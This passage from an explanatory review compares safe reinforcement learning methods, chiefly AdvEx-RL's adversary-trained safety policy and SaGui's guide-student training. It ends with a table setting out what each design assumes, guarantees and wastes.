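A guard can also learn what is dangerous. In *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani train an adversary policy that earns reward for breaking the safety rules, then train a safety policy to behave as differently from it as possible. When the task policy proposes an action, their AdvEx-RL system estimates how much harm would follow if the adversary took over afterwards. If the estimate is above a threshold, the safety policy acts instead. SOOPER's forecast, by contrast, assumes that a cautious policy takes over.

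The method assumes that every state has at least one safe action, but the gas turbine described earlier has none once its humming is strong enough. The two policies could also undo each other's moves forever, with one approaching a danger and the other backing away. Rahman and colleagues looked for such loops in 100,000 test episodes and found none.

AdvEx-RL was tested with some of the agent's actions replaced by random or deliberately harmful ones. In three navigation tasks, it lasted on average for more than 75% of the maximum episode length before breaking a safety rule, and it held up better than seven other methods.

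These tests began only after training, during which the adversary learned by breaking the rules as often as it could. The method therefore suits designers with a realistic simulator, but it doesn't make learning in the real world safe.

Separate policies make it easier to explain an agent's behaviour, because an observer can see which policy chose each action. In a study of 41 people recruited online, about 73% correctly identified how the safety policy protected the agent.

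*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) presents SaGui, a method that guards an agent while it learns its task. SaGui first trains a "guide" in a laboratory or simulator where unsafe actions are acceptable. The guide has no task yet. It earns reward for the distance it moves at each step and has to keep its safety cost within a limit.

A "student" then learns the real task. In each episode, the student acts until its first unsafe contact, and the guide controls the rest. The student also earns extra reward for acting as the guide would, which shrinks as the student becomes safer. SaGui intervenes only after an unsafe contact, whereas SOOPER intervenes when it predicts too high a cost. Waiting for a contact is reasonable if the budget allows several minor ones per episode, but not if the first could be fatal.

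In three Safety Gym environments, with ten runs each, SaGui stayed within the limit throughout the student's training. The only other method to do so used an expert that already knew the task. Agents that trained in the laboratory and then kept learning in the real task were not reliably safe. Training was safe when the guide collected all the data, but the student did not learn the best safe policy. The student exceeded the limit early in training when it collected all the data itself.

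These results leave out the guide's own training, including any violations during it. Yang and colleagues argue that this extra training becomes negligible if the guide helps with enough tasks. For example, two million training steps spread over ten tasks would add 200,000 steps per task. In effect, SaGui moves the safety phase to a setting where violations do no harm.

### Comparing the designs

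The table compares what each design needs, guarantees and wastes. The guarantees hold only if the assumptions do, and most hold with high probability rather than certainty.

| Design | Needed beforehand | Guarantee during learning | What it wastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two phases (SNO-MDP, ActSafe) | A safe start and limits on how fast things change | Safety, but no minimum reward in the safety phase | Trials in places the task never needs |
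| Joint exploration with a fallback (SOOPER) | A safe prior policy and similar limits | Average cost within budget, and a bound on total lost reward | Reward, when the prior policy takes over unnecessarily |
| Joint exploration with a minimum (SBSRL) | A model good enough to certify one safe policy | Average cost within budget | Reward, when the best-looking policy would teach too little |
| Goal-directed exploration (ASE) | A safe start, reliable analogies and known rewards | No harmful action, and a bound on the number of poor steps | Practice for plans that turn out to be unsafe or poor |
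| Guard with a fixed rule (Guardian) | A correct rule for every state | Safety, if the rule is correct | Harmless actions that the rule forbids |
| Guard trained elsewhere (AdvEx-RL, SaGui) | A realistic place where violations do no harm | For SaGui, the guide alone stays within the limit; AdvEx-RL sets no limit on harm | The guard's training, if it serves few tasks |

The choice of method depends largely on what the designer already has. A designer with a good simulator can use it to produce a prior policy or train a guard. One who knows only that a patch of ground is safe and how fast the slope can change would need a method that certifies the surrounding ground step by step.

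Few experiments compare the designs directly. The pendulum test favours joint exploration over two phases, but it is one small task. SNO-MDP's results on Martian terrain favour two phases, but only with early stopping. Wendl and colleagues did not run SOOPER against ActSafe, so their case against separate phases rests on theory, not measured reward. AdvEx-RL and SaGui are both older than SOOPER, and their experiments include neither SNO-MDP nor ActSafe.

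None of these head-to-head tests gives an agent a series of different tasks in the same environment, which is where a full safety phase should do best.
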